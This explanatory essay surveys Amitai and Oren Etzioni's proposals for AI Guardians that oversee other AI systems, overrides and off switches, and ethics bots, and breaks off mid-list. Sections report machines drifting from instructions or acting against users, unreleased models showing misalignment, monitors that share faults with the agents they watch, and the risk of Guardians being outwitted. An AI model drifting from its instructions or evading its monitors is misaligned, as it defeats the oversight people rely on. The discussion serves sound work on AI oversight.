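# Amitai Etzioni on autonomous weapons and keeping AI within law and values

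## Etzioni's view of law, personal morality and machine autonomy

Amitai Etzioni (1929–2023) was an Israeli-American sociologist who turned to artificial intelligence in his late eighties. He became known at Columbia University in the 1960s for studying how organisations get people to comply with their rules. He taught at George Washington University from 1980, and around 1990 he helped found the communitarian movement, a group of scholars and activists who thought American politics had come to prize individual rights and neglect shared duties. His book *The Limits of Privacy* (1999) argued that some privacy protections led to deaths and should give way. He had also fought as a teenager in the Palmach, the commando force of the Jewish underground army in Palestine, and later campaigned against nuclear weapons and the Vietnam War.

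His co-author on AI was his son Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Oren had worked on the problem before: in 1994 he and Daniel Weld published a paper on how to define "harm" precisely enough for software to avoid it. The joint papers of father and son, in order, are these:

- *AI Assisted Ethics* (2016) contains the proposal for ethics bots, programs that would infer a person's moral preferences and instruct that person's machines to follow them.
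- *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016) is a short appeal to computer scientists to build "AI Guardians", programs that oversee other AI programs.
- *Keeping AI Legal* (2016) puts the case for such oversight to lawyers, and takes up intent, liability and whether users should be able to override a machine.
- *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses driverless cars to argue that there is little need to teach machines ethics.
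- *Pros and Cons of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) reviews the military and moral arguments over weapons that select their own targets.
- *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (2017) deals with existential risk, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, as a reply printed in Issues in Science and Technology's *Eyes on AI* sums it up.
- *Robotic Care of Children, the Elderly, and the Sick* (2018) is about machines that share the work of caring with people.

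The paper on care is a chapter of Etzioni's *Happiness is the Wrong Metric* (2018), which also includes the weapons paper and a revised version of the one on driverless cars. The AI papers are easiest to understand in light of the philosophy named in the book's subtitle, *A Liberal Communitarian Response to Populism*.

### Liberal communitarianism

In the 1980s, "communitarian" was a label for philosophers such as Michael Sandel and Charles Taylor, who held that a society needs some shared idea of the good and that the state cannot stay neutral about it. The word then became associated with defenders of authoritarian rule, including Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore. Etzioni (2014) recalls in *Communitarianism revisited* that the philosophers stopped using the term because this association was so damaging. His own circle kept it but added "responsive" or "liberal" in front.

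Liberal communitarianism starts from two values, autonomy and the common good, and neither outranks the other at the outset. Autonomy is a person's right to act on his or her own preferences. The common good includes goods such as public health, basic research and national security, which serve a whole community and whose eventual beneficiaries nobody can name in advance. A civil libertarian, by contrast, would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit a right, and a security hawk would do the reverse. Etzioni (2012), in *A Liberal Communitarian Conception of Privacy*, finds his own view in the US Constitution. The First Amendment is absolute ("Congress shall make no law"), but the Fourth forbids only unreasonable searches, which implies that some searches are reasonable.

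The right balance between autonomy and the common good also depends on the society. Etzioni (2011), in *On a communitarian approach to bioethics*, says that a communitarian in Singapore or Iran should press for more autonomy, while one in the United States of the 1980s should have pressed for more attention to the common good.

Etzioni supplied tests for limiting a right because an official deciding a case needs more than the advice to balance competing claims. He reworded and renumbered the tests over the years, but their substance stayed fairly stable.

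In the 2018 book, Etzioni's first condition for changing the law is a "well-documented and large-scale threat to the common good", because changing the law without grave reason erodes its legitimacy. The political scientist James Morone worried that elites could stir up a panic and pass it off as such a threat. Etzioni replied in 2001 that this may well happen, but that his criterion rests on what analysts and critics observe. This reply doesn't resolve the problem, because somebody still has to choose the analysts.

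The gain to the common good must also be significant relative to the loss of autonomy. Etzioni favors autonomy where a policy would curb it a great deal for a minor gain, but thinks policy should favor the common good where the gain is substantial and the sacrifice minimal. He offers less guidance when both are large. Before accepting any loss, officials should look for a way to avoid it. For example, researchers can use medical records with the names removed, and a school that must test its bus drivers for drugs can detect cheating by checking the temperature of the urine sample instead of having someone watch the driver produce it.

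Finally, whoever limits a right must deal with the side effects and answer for the result. A state that tests newborns for HIV also learns something about their mothers, so it must keep the results confidential or a mother may lose her job, housing or insurance. Etzioni also argues that the more closely others oversee a government agency, the more leeway a free society can give it. The Etzionis later applied much the same reasoning to machines. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* calls for giving AI systems "a great degree of latitude" to learn, with a second layer of programs watching for breaches.

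### What the law settles and what it leaves to each person

The AI papers rest on a distinction between two kinds of value. A community enforces some values by law because it considers them too important to leave to individual choice. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* gives the bans on murder, rape and theft as examples. The community lets each person decide whether to act on other values, such as by giving to charity, donating an organ or volunteering.

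Driving involves both law and personal morality. The law requires all drivers to stop at stop signs, keep to the speed limit and stay sober, and the police tow, fine or jail those who do not. The driver decides whether to help a stranded motorist, buy the cleaner fuel or lend the car to a friend, though other people may praise or shame him for his choice.

This view draws on Etzioni's early work on organisations, where he found only three ways to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't: force them, pay them or convince them. People who are forced do as little as they can get away with, while people who are convinced act willingly. Etzioni illustrates the difference with two American bans. Prohibition was introduced before the public had agreed that drinking was wrong. It failed to suppress alcohol, corrupted the police and the courts, and is the only constitutional amendment the country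 has repealed. Supporters of the ban on smoking in public places spent some 25 years persuading people first, and the laws then needed almost no enforcement. A liberal communitarian therefore prefers persuasion and keeps the law as a last resort.

People learn the "personal" values from their families and communities and feel pressure from others when they ignore them, so these values are not private in a libertarian's sense. In the 2017 article, Etzioni and Etzioni contrast legal enforcement with "personal choices". In the 2018 revision, they contrast it with "informal social controls", though the acts they discuss are the same.

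Etzioni and Etzioni use this division to answer the many writers on machine ethics who argue that a driverless car must be able to reason about morality because it faces countless choices with moral weight. They reply that society has already made a large share of those choices. Neither the car nor its owner gets to decide whether to speed, tailgate or run a red light. The remaining choices belong to the owner, and by definition society has judged them, "rightly or wrongly", not to be significantly harmful.

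The line between values enforced by law and those left to personal morality varies from place to place. French law requires people to help a stranger in danger, while in the United States custom only encourages it. Both kinds of value can also apply to a single manoeuvre. The law requires a car to yield to pedestrians, and a considerate driver gives them more room than the law demands.

The legal side is not always clear-cut either. An AI researcher pointed out to the Etzionis that a yield sign, unlike a stop sign, leaves room for judgment. They replied, in the 2018 version, that computers already play chess, which requires responding to another player's moves, and that a car could in any case follow a cruder rule, such as waiting until other cars are at least five lengths away. That is a fair answer about yield signs, but it doesn't work as well for a case they take from the engineer Noah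 Goodall, in which a driver crosses a double yellow line to get around an obstacle when the next lane is empty, because the driver has to judge when to break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit.

### Moral dialogue

Legislatures and courts have the authority to decide which values the law will enforce. The Etzionis write in *Keeping AI Legal* that there is "no Supreme Court for ethics" to decide the rest, and that nobody should want one. Communities work out their moral values through what Etzioni calls moral dialogues.

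A moral dialogue is a long public argument about values, which people carry on over dinner, at work, in places of worship and in the press. It is often heated, and it has no clear beginning or end and no rules of procedure. Etzioni distinguishes it from the calm, evidence-driven deliberation that political philosophers tend to recommend. People deliberating about the death penalty, for example, would ask whether executions deter crime, while people in a moral dialogue would ask whether the state should ever deliberately take a life.

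One of Etzioni's cases is the American redefinition of death. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that an irreversible coma should count as death, but its report did little to change public opinion. Then a young woman, Karen Ann Quinlan, fell into a persistent vegetative state, and her parents sued the hospital when it refused to take her off life support. Her condition did not even meet the Harvard definition. But according to Etzioni, the case started a nationwide discussion that slowly led to a consensus that brain death is death.

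Same-sex marriage is another example. In 1996 President Clinton signed a law defining marriage as the union of a man and a woman, and in 2015 the Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage nationwide. Etzioni notes that support in Gallup's polls rose from 27% in 1996 to 55% in 2014. Opinion therefore moved well before the Court ruled, but it isn't clear from these figures how much of the change came from argument and how much from younger people replacing older ones.

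Etzioni did not think that agreement makes a decision right. A community can agree unanimously on a lynching. If one hospital ethics committee votes 5 to 0 and another votes 3 to 2 on the same case, Etzioni says, the unanimous ruling is easier to follow but has no greater moral value. He held that a few moral truths are self-evident and that people can use them to judge what any community decides. Not all of his allies agreed, and the sociologist Robert Bellah objected to the phrase "universal values" when they drafted the movement's platform.

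### Machine autonomy and moral autonomy

If society and the owner together supply the values, the machine does not need its own. The Etzionis think it is misleading to call driverless cars "autonomous", as people routinely do, because in a liberal democracy the word suggests self-government and rights.

They treat a machine's autonomy as a matter of degree, and Etzioni and Etzioni mark out the scale with three tools:

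- A hammer has none. When it misses the nail, the explanation is the user's inexperience or poor eyesight.
- A simple GPS has a very small measure. It compares several routes and recommends one, but it does so by a criterion, such as the shortest distance, that a programmer gave it.
- A GPS that takes account of traffic has a significant amount. It works with many guidelines, some of which conflict, and it gathers information on the way and reroutes the driver around an accident.

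Machines that learn are more autonomous. For example, a car instructed to obey the speed limit may detect that other cars exceed it and start speeding too.

A colleague who read a draft objected that even this autonomy is an illusion. He said a machine's "decisions" merely reflect outside forces, as when a gust of wind blows a missile off course and someone says that it "decided" to turn. The Etzionis do not try to refute him, but assume for the sake of discussion that smart machines have a significant measure of autonomy and ask what kind it is.

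The Etzionis draw on the military ethicist George Lucas, who separates machine autonomy from moral autonomy. A Roomba vacuum cleaner and a Patriot missile both carry out their missions and adapt to unforeseen circumstances with very little human oversight, but neither can change or abort its mission on moral grounds. The Etzionis also quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2015 that a robot told to make a good dinner may invent a new dish but cannot decide to murder its owner. Even a weapon that picks its own targets has only "second hand" autonomy, in the words of the 2018 book, because a human set its mission and programmed it to choose.

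On this view, overruling a machine does not wrong it. Rewiring an autonomous person's brain would be horrifying, but a car that has learned to tailgate is a malfunctioning tool, and its makers may reprogram it as they like. People also remain responsible for what machines do. Makers who leave out sufficient controls are responsible for the damage, just as a man who cuts the leash of his badly trained bulldog is responsible for what the dog does next.

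This is in some tension with *Keeping AI Legal*, where the Etzionis warn that smart machines may counteract the instructions of their makers and users. The two claims are compatible if learning changes only how a machine pursues its goal, as with the speeding car, which still takes its passenger where he asked to go. The view of machines as tools thus depends on the goal staying fixed. The Etzionis thought it "far from evident" that machines could develop a will to dominate their makers, though they did not rule it out for the remote future.

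### AI minds and AI partners

The Etzionis also complain that people talk about AI as if it were one thing. They distinguish two kinds by purpose, which they call AI minds and AI partners. AI minds are programs meant to reason and decide as people do, or better, and so to replace them. The Turing test, which a program passes if nobody can tell its responses from a person's, tests for an AI mind. AI partners are programs that assist people. A partner has to be better than a human only at certain decisions, and it works within limits that people set or under their close supervision. Other writers have called AI partners "intelligence augmentation".

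A robot that watches a child while the parents work nearby in the house is a partner, and so is one that reminds an elderly patient to take her medicine and alerts the staff if she leaves the room. In 2017, Etzioni and Etzioni classed Google's car as an AI mind because Google had removed the steering wheel and brake pedal from its recent models, and Tesla's as a partner because the driver had to keep both hands on the wheel and stay alert. This kind of partnership depends on the human paying attention. At the start of the same article, they mention a fatal crash in May 2016 that involved a Tesla on autopilot travelling nine miles an hour over the limit.

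The Etzionis prefer partners mainly because people and machines are good at different things. A care robot is reliable about medicines but poor at comforting someone who is grieving or afraid. Machines also lack the attributes that a moral agent needs, and these would be very hard to build into them. Humans have these attributes, so in a partnership the human can act as the moral agent for both. An AI mind that acted with no human involved would have to make moral decisions itself. People would then have to hold it at least partly responsible, and the question of whom to ticket when a driverless car speeds would become pressing. They add that the fear of machines dominating humans applies mainly to AI minds.

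They limit this judgment to "the foreseeable future" and concede that, as partners improve, the difference between partners and minds could shrink and one day disappear. In 2017 they saw the opposite mistake as more pressing: people expected, or feared, that partners with rather limited abilities would behave like minds.

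## AI programs that check other AI programs against the law

The Etzionis' way of letting machines learn freely without breaking the law was the AI Guardian, which watches an "operational" AI, meaning one that runs a car, a drone or a bank's loan desk. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* and *Keeping AI Legal* both argue for it, in roughly these steps:

1. Operational AI programs keep learning after release, so they may drift away from the guidelines their programmers gave them.
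2. They are opaque. Nobody can retrace how a program reached a decision, and the program keeps no record of the steps.
3. They act on their own, sometimes against the wishes of their makers or users. Some drivers complained that automatic emergency brakes stopped the car for no reason and held it in a straight line while they tried to steer.
4. Auditors, inspectors and police officers therefore cannot tell without help whether such a program obeys the law, let alone in real time.
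5. So AI programs must do at least part of the overseeing.

Each of the first three premises rules out a familiar safeguard. If a car's behaviour drifts, a certificate issued before sale is of little use a year later. If the program is opaque, an expert witness who examines it after an accident can't explain what it did. And if a machine makes countless decisions on its own, a supervisor has no time to approve them.

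The evidence for drift is weaker than the Etzionis suggest. Their standard example is a car that learns to speed by watching other cars, but their source is a BBC report headlined "Google's Driverless Cars Designed to Exceed Speed Limit". If the headline is right, Google's engineers chose to let the cars speed. The Etzionis' argument doesn't depend entirely on drift, because an opaque program that never changes is still hard to check.

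### The types of AI Guardian

The Etzionis thought AI researchers had neglected oversight because many of them shared the early internet's ideal of a "flat" community in which nobody supervises anyone else. Most other institutions have a second tier that oversees the first, such as accountants in businesses and principals in schools, and the main Guardians have similar jobs.

- **Interrogator:** It investigates after something has gone wrong. If a company buys several hundred drones and they keep crashing, an interrogator would work out whether workers opposed to drones sabotaged them, whether the design is faulty or whether the problem lies in the AI that flies them.
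- **Auditor:** It reviews a program's decisions. Hospitals use a system called APACHE to help choose treatments in intensive care, and a doctor who fears a lawsuit may hesitate to go against it. The hospital would want an auditor to check those decisions.
- **Monitor:** It works alongside the operational AI. In a driverless car, it would constantly check the speed limit and the distance to other cars.
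- **Enforcer:** It acts on a breach. If hackers keep breaking into a military contractor's computers, an enforcer would warn the contractor. If the contractor ignored the warnings, it would alert the contractor's clients or suspend its security clearance.

The Etzionis also count ethics bots as Guardians, although these follow the user's moral preferences rather than the law.

They expected Guardians to be far cheaper than human inspectors. They also expected them to be less likely to misuse trade secrets or private data, because a program has no interests of its own. However, the people who run the program do have interests and could misuse the information themselves.

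They left the engineering to others but suggested starting points. Researchers could formalise laws and values, as Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld had attempted with "harm" in 1994. They could also train programs on legal and ethical dilemmas labelled with the desired outcome, or build systems that make an AI easier to switch off. Weld and Oren Etzioni had predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the prediction and notes that it has not come true.

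### The bank-loan case

In an imaginary lawsuit in *Keeping AI Legal*, black applicants sue a bank for turning down a disproportionate share of their loan applications. The bank's officials reply that an AI program has made these decisions for the past three years. When they selected it, they stipulated that it must not use race or any stand-in for race, such as zip code. The plaintiffs then show that the bank refused black applicants whose credit scores were at least as good as those of white applicants it accepted.

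The court now knows that the program discriminated, but not why. The Etzionis think it has to find out, because the law generally punishes deliberate offences more harshly than unintended ones, as with murder and manslaughter. The bank may have told the programmers to use race, despite its denial, or the program may have learned from the data that race is an efficient stand-in for class, education and geography. An expert witness could not determine which happened by reading the program, so the court would need an interrogator.

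Etzioni and Etzioni do not explain how an interrogator would do this. It would first have to show that race, or something correlated with it, drove the decisions, which it could test by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the suspect detail. Then it would have to trace the cause to an instruction, to the choice of training data or to later learning. This is harder, because a program instructed to use race and a program that learned to use it from the data might make identical decisions. To tell them apart, the interrogator would need the earlier versions, the data and the bank's orders to its supplier. Lawyers already obtain such evidence through documents and testimony. An interrogator might analyse it faster, but only if someone had kept it.

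A second case in the article is easier to resolve. A bank's program calls in the loan of a cancer patient, and the interrogator has to establish how the program identified the illness. The program may have used hospital records that someone obtained illegally, or it may have inferred the illness from the patient's purchases, such as a wig, a lot of soap and vitamin supplements, an inference that was legal when the Etzionis wrote. A log of the data the program received could help greatly in determining which happened.

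The emphasis on intent also needs qualifying. The Etzionis cite *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) in support, but that US Supreme Court case is best known for holding that an employer can break civil rights law without meaning to discriminate, if a hiring requirement screens out black applicants and has no bearing on the job. Where a law uses this standard, known as disparate impact, plaintiffs do not have to prove intent, and the interrogator's findings would matter mainly for the penalty.

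Later writers have asked whether an AI itself can have intent. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, warn that legal concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that most of the legal scholars and computer scientists who discussed the problem in Cambridge in August 2025 preferred to attribute to an AI whatever mental state best explains its behaviour. The court in the bank case has a more familiar task, because it mainly needs to know what the bank and its programmers intended.

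### Override and the off switch

The Etzionis also had to decide whether users may overrule a machine. A passenger who sees people trapped in a burning car should be able to stop and help, and someone rushing to hospital should be able to exceed the speed limit. But drunk or enraged passengers would abuse an override. Cars that coordinate their movements would also be less safe if any passenger could override their own car. The Etzionis call this the "communitarian side" of the argument.

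They nevertheless favour an override. They argue that free societies rarely stop people from modifying what they own, and usually punish misuse afterwards. As a future compromise, they suggest that the car would obey its passenger, but would pull over and stop if the passenger then did something dangerous. The program could "assess each override and could overrule some".

On the road, then, the program has more authority than the passenger. Yet the Etzionis end the article by demanding an off switch that gives humans ultimate control over both operational AI and Guardians. In the last footnote, they try to reconcile the two positions by distinguishing between using a machine and deciding to stop using it. Anyone who drives the car is subject to its monitor, but can escape the monitor by idling the car or giving it up. The Etzionis say the same should hold for all instruments.

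That works for the car's passenger, but not for a pedestrian or a loan applicant, who does not use the program and cannot switch it off. The Etzionis did not keep to the distinction either. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (2017) gives, as one example of human authority over Guardians, letting a driverless car speed when the passenger is seriously ill. That passenger overrules the monitor while still using the car.

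O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, take a stricter view of high-stakes settings such as government. They want AI agents, which they define as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, to refuse illegal orders even from the people the agents serve. They argue that punishment after the fact is a weak safeguard in government because the law often gives officials immunity.

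### Guardians against surveillance

The Etzionis wanted Guardians to watch the state as well. They begin by observing that free societies do not want the law fully enforced. Most people have at some point smoked a joint, driven too fast after a few drinks or failed to pay a gift tax, so full enforcement would catch almost everyone. This is one reason civil libertarians object to "fishing expeditions", in which the police use a targeted search to look for evidence of any offence, and why a warrant must state what the police are looking for.

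AI makes it easy to fish for information about people. A shop's security camera records a few facts about one place and keeps them briefly. Microsoft's Domain Awareness System, which New York City first tested in 2012, combines data from security cameras, speed cameras, licence-plate readers and radiation detectors across the city. It stores the data for five years or more, and the authorities can use them to build a profile of a person's public life.

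The Etzionis propose laws that would make toll booths and cameras erase their data after a short time, except in cases such as a terrorist attack or a child abduction. Other laws would forbid pooling and analyzing sensitive information, such as medical data, and would forbid using innocuous facts to infer sensitive ones, which would outlaw the bank's inference from the wig and the soap. Governments would then require Guardians to audit surveillance programs for compliance. The Etzionis do not settle who would run these Guardians, and a police department that audited itself would be a poor check.

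The objection to full enforcement also applies to the monitor in the car. A program that constantly checks the speed limit comes close to enforcing it fully, though the override makes enforcement less strict. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the same concern about AI that follows the law automatically. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, including traffic laws, so an AI should probably not obey every law perfectly. The Etzionis do not say how much lawbreaking a monitor should allow.

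### Existential risk and regulation

*Keeping AI Legal* closes with a reply to "AI doomsayers", the Etzionis' name for researchers at places such as MIT, Cambridge and Berkeley who warn that machines may surpass human intelligence and turn on their makers. The Etzionis accept that a malfunction could be disastrous, for example in a nuclear plant, but they consider a rebellion a remote possibility. They also doubt that a ban would help, because they think it would forfeit large benefits and question whether anyone could enforce it worldwide. They add that earlier prophets of doom, such as the Luddites, were wrong, although the Luddites feared for their livelihoods and did not predict the end of humanity.

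The 2017 article gives their main reason for calm, which is that machines, however smart, "have no goals or motivations of their own". Driverless cars, for instance, have no reason to march on Washington. This answers the fear of machines that resent their makers, but *Keeping AI Legal* itself quotes a scenario in which a machine causes disaster without rebelling, by pursuing a goal that people gave it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine, programmed to make paper clips, that turns everything on Earth into paper clips, including people.

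By 2026 AI developers were already dealing with a version of this problem, though one far milder than a rebellion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a journalist quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz that the company had slowed its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Misalignment means a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. The slowdown suggests that one company can pause when it sees a reason to, but it is little evidence of whether a worldwide ban would hold.

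The Etzionis opposed regulating AI as a whole. They agreed with a Stanford study panel that AI "isn't any one thing" and that its risks differ from one field to another. They also argued that restrictions would sacrifice benefits, since AI already helped to detect cancer, find disaster victims and catch credit card fraud. In one study, a robot sewed up a cut intestine better than human surgeons did, and needed no help in 60% of the trials. Oren Etzioni added in his 2017 newspaper essay *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that if the United States slowed its AI development, countries such as China would overtake it.

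They were more willing to act on particular uses of AI, and supported a pause in the development of autonomous weapons. They also asked for a nonpartisan review of the evidence on whether AI threatens jobs. If the review confirmed the danger, they wanted a "Cyber Age Commission", modelled on the 9/11 Commission, to consider measures such as a basic income and shorter working weeks, and to start a national dialogue about what people want.

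A bioethics scholar replied in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the article gave the false impression that AI would need very little regulation. The scholar agreed that existential fears did not justify regulating the whole field, but called for standards, testing and a way to make industry comply. In the same summer as the Etzionis' article, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) set out the case for regulating AI before something goes wrong, whereas governments had typically regulated cars and medicines afterwards. In a later essay, *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, Oren Etzioni accepts that regulation is "necessary to prevent harm" but calls it blunt and slow, and offers guidelines for regulating applications of AI.

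Etzioni and his son Oren had put more faith in Guardians, writing in 2016 that maintaining the law in the cyber age "requires new instruments much more than ...". But someone has to make people use these instruments. A bank that would rather not know why its program refuses applicants has little reason to buy an interrogator unless a court or statute requires it to.

### Who guards the Guardians

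A Guardian that learns may itself drift, and it may be just as opaque as the program it checks. If people cannot tell unaided whether the loan program discriminates, it is hard to see how they could tell whether the interrogator's report is right. O'Keefe and colleagues give an example of a checker going wrong. An AI designed to refuse illegal orders might learn, without instruction, that men are more likely to commit violent crimes, and then discriminate as the bank's program does, refusing a man's request that it would have granted to a woman.

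*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* compares a Guardian to a circuit breaker, a reliable device that is much simpler than a home's electrical system and that a person can trip in an emergency. A Guardian doesn't need to be more intelligent than the program it oversees, but it must be capable enough to avoid being outwitted. Yet *Keeping AI Legal* argues that Guardians must become smarter as operational AI improves, because human intelligence is unlikely to keep pace. The circuit breaker comparison doesn't cover this need, since a breaker doesn't have to be upgraded when household appliances become more sophisticated.

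The analogy supports the monitor but offers little reassurance about the interrogator. A monitor that compares a car's speed with the limit needs a sensor, a map and a simple rule. Engineers can build it without machine learning, so it will not drift. An interrogator that finds out why a loan program refuses black applicants must be much more capable, and it may well be opaque too.

In 2016 the Etzionis admitted that they had "no new answer" to the old question of who will guard the guardians. They offered several partial answers in the 2017 article:

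- People design Guardians for oversight, whereas they design operational programs for efficiency. A Guardian is therefore under less pressure to cut corners, but its purpose does not make it any easier to understand.
- Guardians would earn reputations, as human auditors do, and people seeking oversight would avoid the unreliable ones. But a company under suspicion may prefer a lenient auditor.
- A third layer of programs could check the second. This helps if the layers make different mistakes, and much less if the same company trained them all on the same data.
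- Humans would remain the final authority and could shut everything down. But they need to know when to do so, and they were relying on the Guardians to tell them.

They conceded that they knew of no way to build a perfect system.

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* gives the final say to the humans who "build and employ" the technology, because they must answer for it. In the bank case, the defendant would therefore have the final say over the program interrogating its own software. According to the article, courts and law enforcement would also use their own Guardians, which would help. But it does not explain what happens if the bank's Guardian clears the program and the court's Guardian does not.

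### AI monitoring, law-following AI and audits

AI developers now use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's layered monitoring system. The first layer consists of activation probes, which read signals inside a model as it works. The next layers are a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond. These layers resemble the tiers that the Etzionis proposed, but this does not show that the Etzionis influenced OpenAI. The system looks for misalignment and unauthorised behaviour, which is different from checking for breaches of the law.

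A post on OpenAI's alignment blog lends some support to the premise that people need such help. It describes how reasoning models can identify misbehaviour from users' reactions even when the users have not noticed anything wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that all its methods, including monitoring, have gaps, and it combines monitoring with other safeguards.

Who guards the Guardians is now a practical question. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. The monitor and the agent may therefore come from the same company and share some faults. In response, monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its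 claims about the monitors, including whether the monitors cover all internal uses. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who said in July 2026 that the company had taken down a "well loved" internal system for further testing, although this slowed its own work. The case shows that builders sometimes use their own off switch against their immediate interests, but OpenAI still made the decision itself.

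Researchers working on law-following AI want to build legal compliance into the agent itself instead of a second program. Earlier scholars tended to assume that somebody would have to translate legal rules into code, much as the Etzionis suggested formalising them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. Future agents could find the relevant law themselves and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The approach would still need something like an auditor to test whether a given agent follows the law well enough.

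The Etzionis have a modest place in this literature. Kolt and colleagues cite both 2016 papers among the proposals to use law in aligning AI. The workshop proceedings, which Lawfare published, list several works with similar ideas but not the Etzionis'.

Kolt and colleagues note that laws in California and New York refer to the risk that an advanced model might do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Illinois will go further on oversight by requiring large developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Those developers will no longer be free to decide whether anyone checks them. But the audits cover the companies that develop the most advanced models, so a court could not use them to learn why a particular bank's program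 refused a loan.

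## Programs that infer a person's moral preferences

The law limits how fast a car may go but doesn't determine whether it should stop for a hitchhiker. For choices the law leaves to each person, the Etzionis proposed the ethics bot, a program that infers its owner's values and instructs the owner's machines to follow them. In 2016, they presented it as the best remaining option after ruling out the others.

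### What the Etzionis reject

A manufacturer could poll the community and program its machines to match the answers, but agreement on general values does not settle the specific questions a programmer must answer. People who agree that the environment deserves protection still disagree about emission limits and about whether a car should idle at a stop sign. Poll results also vary with the wording and order of the questions and with who asks them, and the same person may answer differently when asked again. The Etzionis allow that some kind of poll may be unavoidable for machines that a whole community uses, such as public cameras that pick out people behaving uncivilly.

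Owners could instead set every option themselves. Tesla lets them choose the distance to the car ahead. The Etzionis accept this, but they think people will not make more than a few such choices. Facebook users complained that even its five main privacy settings were too complicated. The Etzionis cite studies of retirement saving and organ donation in which most people kept the default, even when the choice was a simple yes or no.

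Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into machines, have two other approaches. In the "top-down" approach, programmers give the machine a moral philosophy and have it derive conclusions from it. The Etzionis object that every philosophy sometimes leads to conclusions that many people find unacceptable. Kant's ban on lying would oblige a person to tell a murderer where his intended victim is, and a car that minimises total damage might choose to crash into the cheaper of two cars. If manufacturers offered both utilitarian and Buddhist cars, buyers might have to study philosophy to choose between them.

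In the "bottom-up" approach, the machine learns ethics by watching people. Crashes that force a choice between victims are too rare for a car to learn from a single driver. In 2013 there were 77 injuries and about one death for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so the car would have to follow the driver for several lifetimes. Pooling the experience of millions of drivers would provide enough cases, but Etzioni and Etzioni write that observing people will teach machines not "what is ethical, but what is common", which includes speeding, tailgating and road rage.

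Both approaches also assume that a machine can be a moral agent, which the Etzionis doubt. In the 2018 version of the article, they say that a moral agent must be aware of itself and of its power to affect a situation, understand moral principles, and have a motive to act on them. They say that such a motive requires passions.

### Who would buy a self-sacrificing car

Etzioni and Etzioni support their distrust of popular opinion by citing *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reports six online surveys of US residents. Each survey had between 182 and 451 respondents. The respondents, who were paid 25 cents each, read about a driverless car that must kill either pedestrians or its own passenger.

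In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved. But when respondents imagined riding with a family member, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that would protect them both at a median of 50 out of 100, and one that would sacrifice them at a median of 19.

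Most respondents did not want the law to settle the matter either. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 if the government did not regulate its crash decisions and 21 if it required the car to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people agree that everyone would be better off with self-sacrificing cars, yet each has a reason to ride in a self-protective one. They warn that a legal requirement could increase deaths overall by putting buyers off a safer technology. However, the respondents were not necessarily representative of the country and were guessing about a product they could not yet buy.

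The Etzionis conclude that carmakers should not heed "the voice of the masses". But when asked what was moral, most respondents in the study gave the answer that the Etzionis would presumably call ethical. They gave selfish answers only about what they would buy. An ethics bot that relied on purchases would infer selfish preferences, so the study counts against the bot at least as much as against polls.

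### Trolley problems and the random choice

These surveys adapt the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Etzioni and Etzioni think such stories are useful for teaching philosophy but a poor guide for machines. The stories allow only two options, both terrible. They also treat all lives as equal, whereas most people would distinguish between a child and a 95-year-old with terminal cancer. The Etzionis cite the legal adage that hard cases make bad law, and compare trolley problems to the "ticking time bomb" story that people use to justify torture.

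For crashes that nobody foresaw, they would let the car choose at random whom to harm. No-fault insurance, which pays victims without proof of blame, would cover the injuries. If a situation kept recurring, humans would update the program.

Drawing lots is hard to carry out because the car must first identify the parties, and a car that can do that could follow a rule instead. The car in the Etzionis' example, which was confused by a metallic balloon, could do neither. A random choice is also a moral position, since it gives ten pedestrians the same chance as one passenger. Such crashes are rare, but Bonnefon and colleagues point out that with millions of cars on the road even improbable events will happen, and that programmers must decide beforehand what the car will do.

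### How an ethics bot would work

The Etzionis' main example is a driver who cares about the environment. Her bot would work as follows:

1. It collects many thousands of items about what she has done, from the public internet and from her own computers and devices.
2. It finds that she buys recycled paper and local food, drives a Prius, gives to the Sierra Club and never buys Styrofoam cups. It infers that she places a high value on protecting the environment.
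3. It instructs her car to buy cleaner fuel, to use the air conditioning only in hot weather and to turn off the engine at stops. The same profile guides her other machines, so her financial program invests in green companies.
4. It updates the profile at regular intervals, because her values may change.
5. She can override any instruction or edit the profile.
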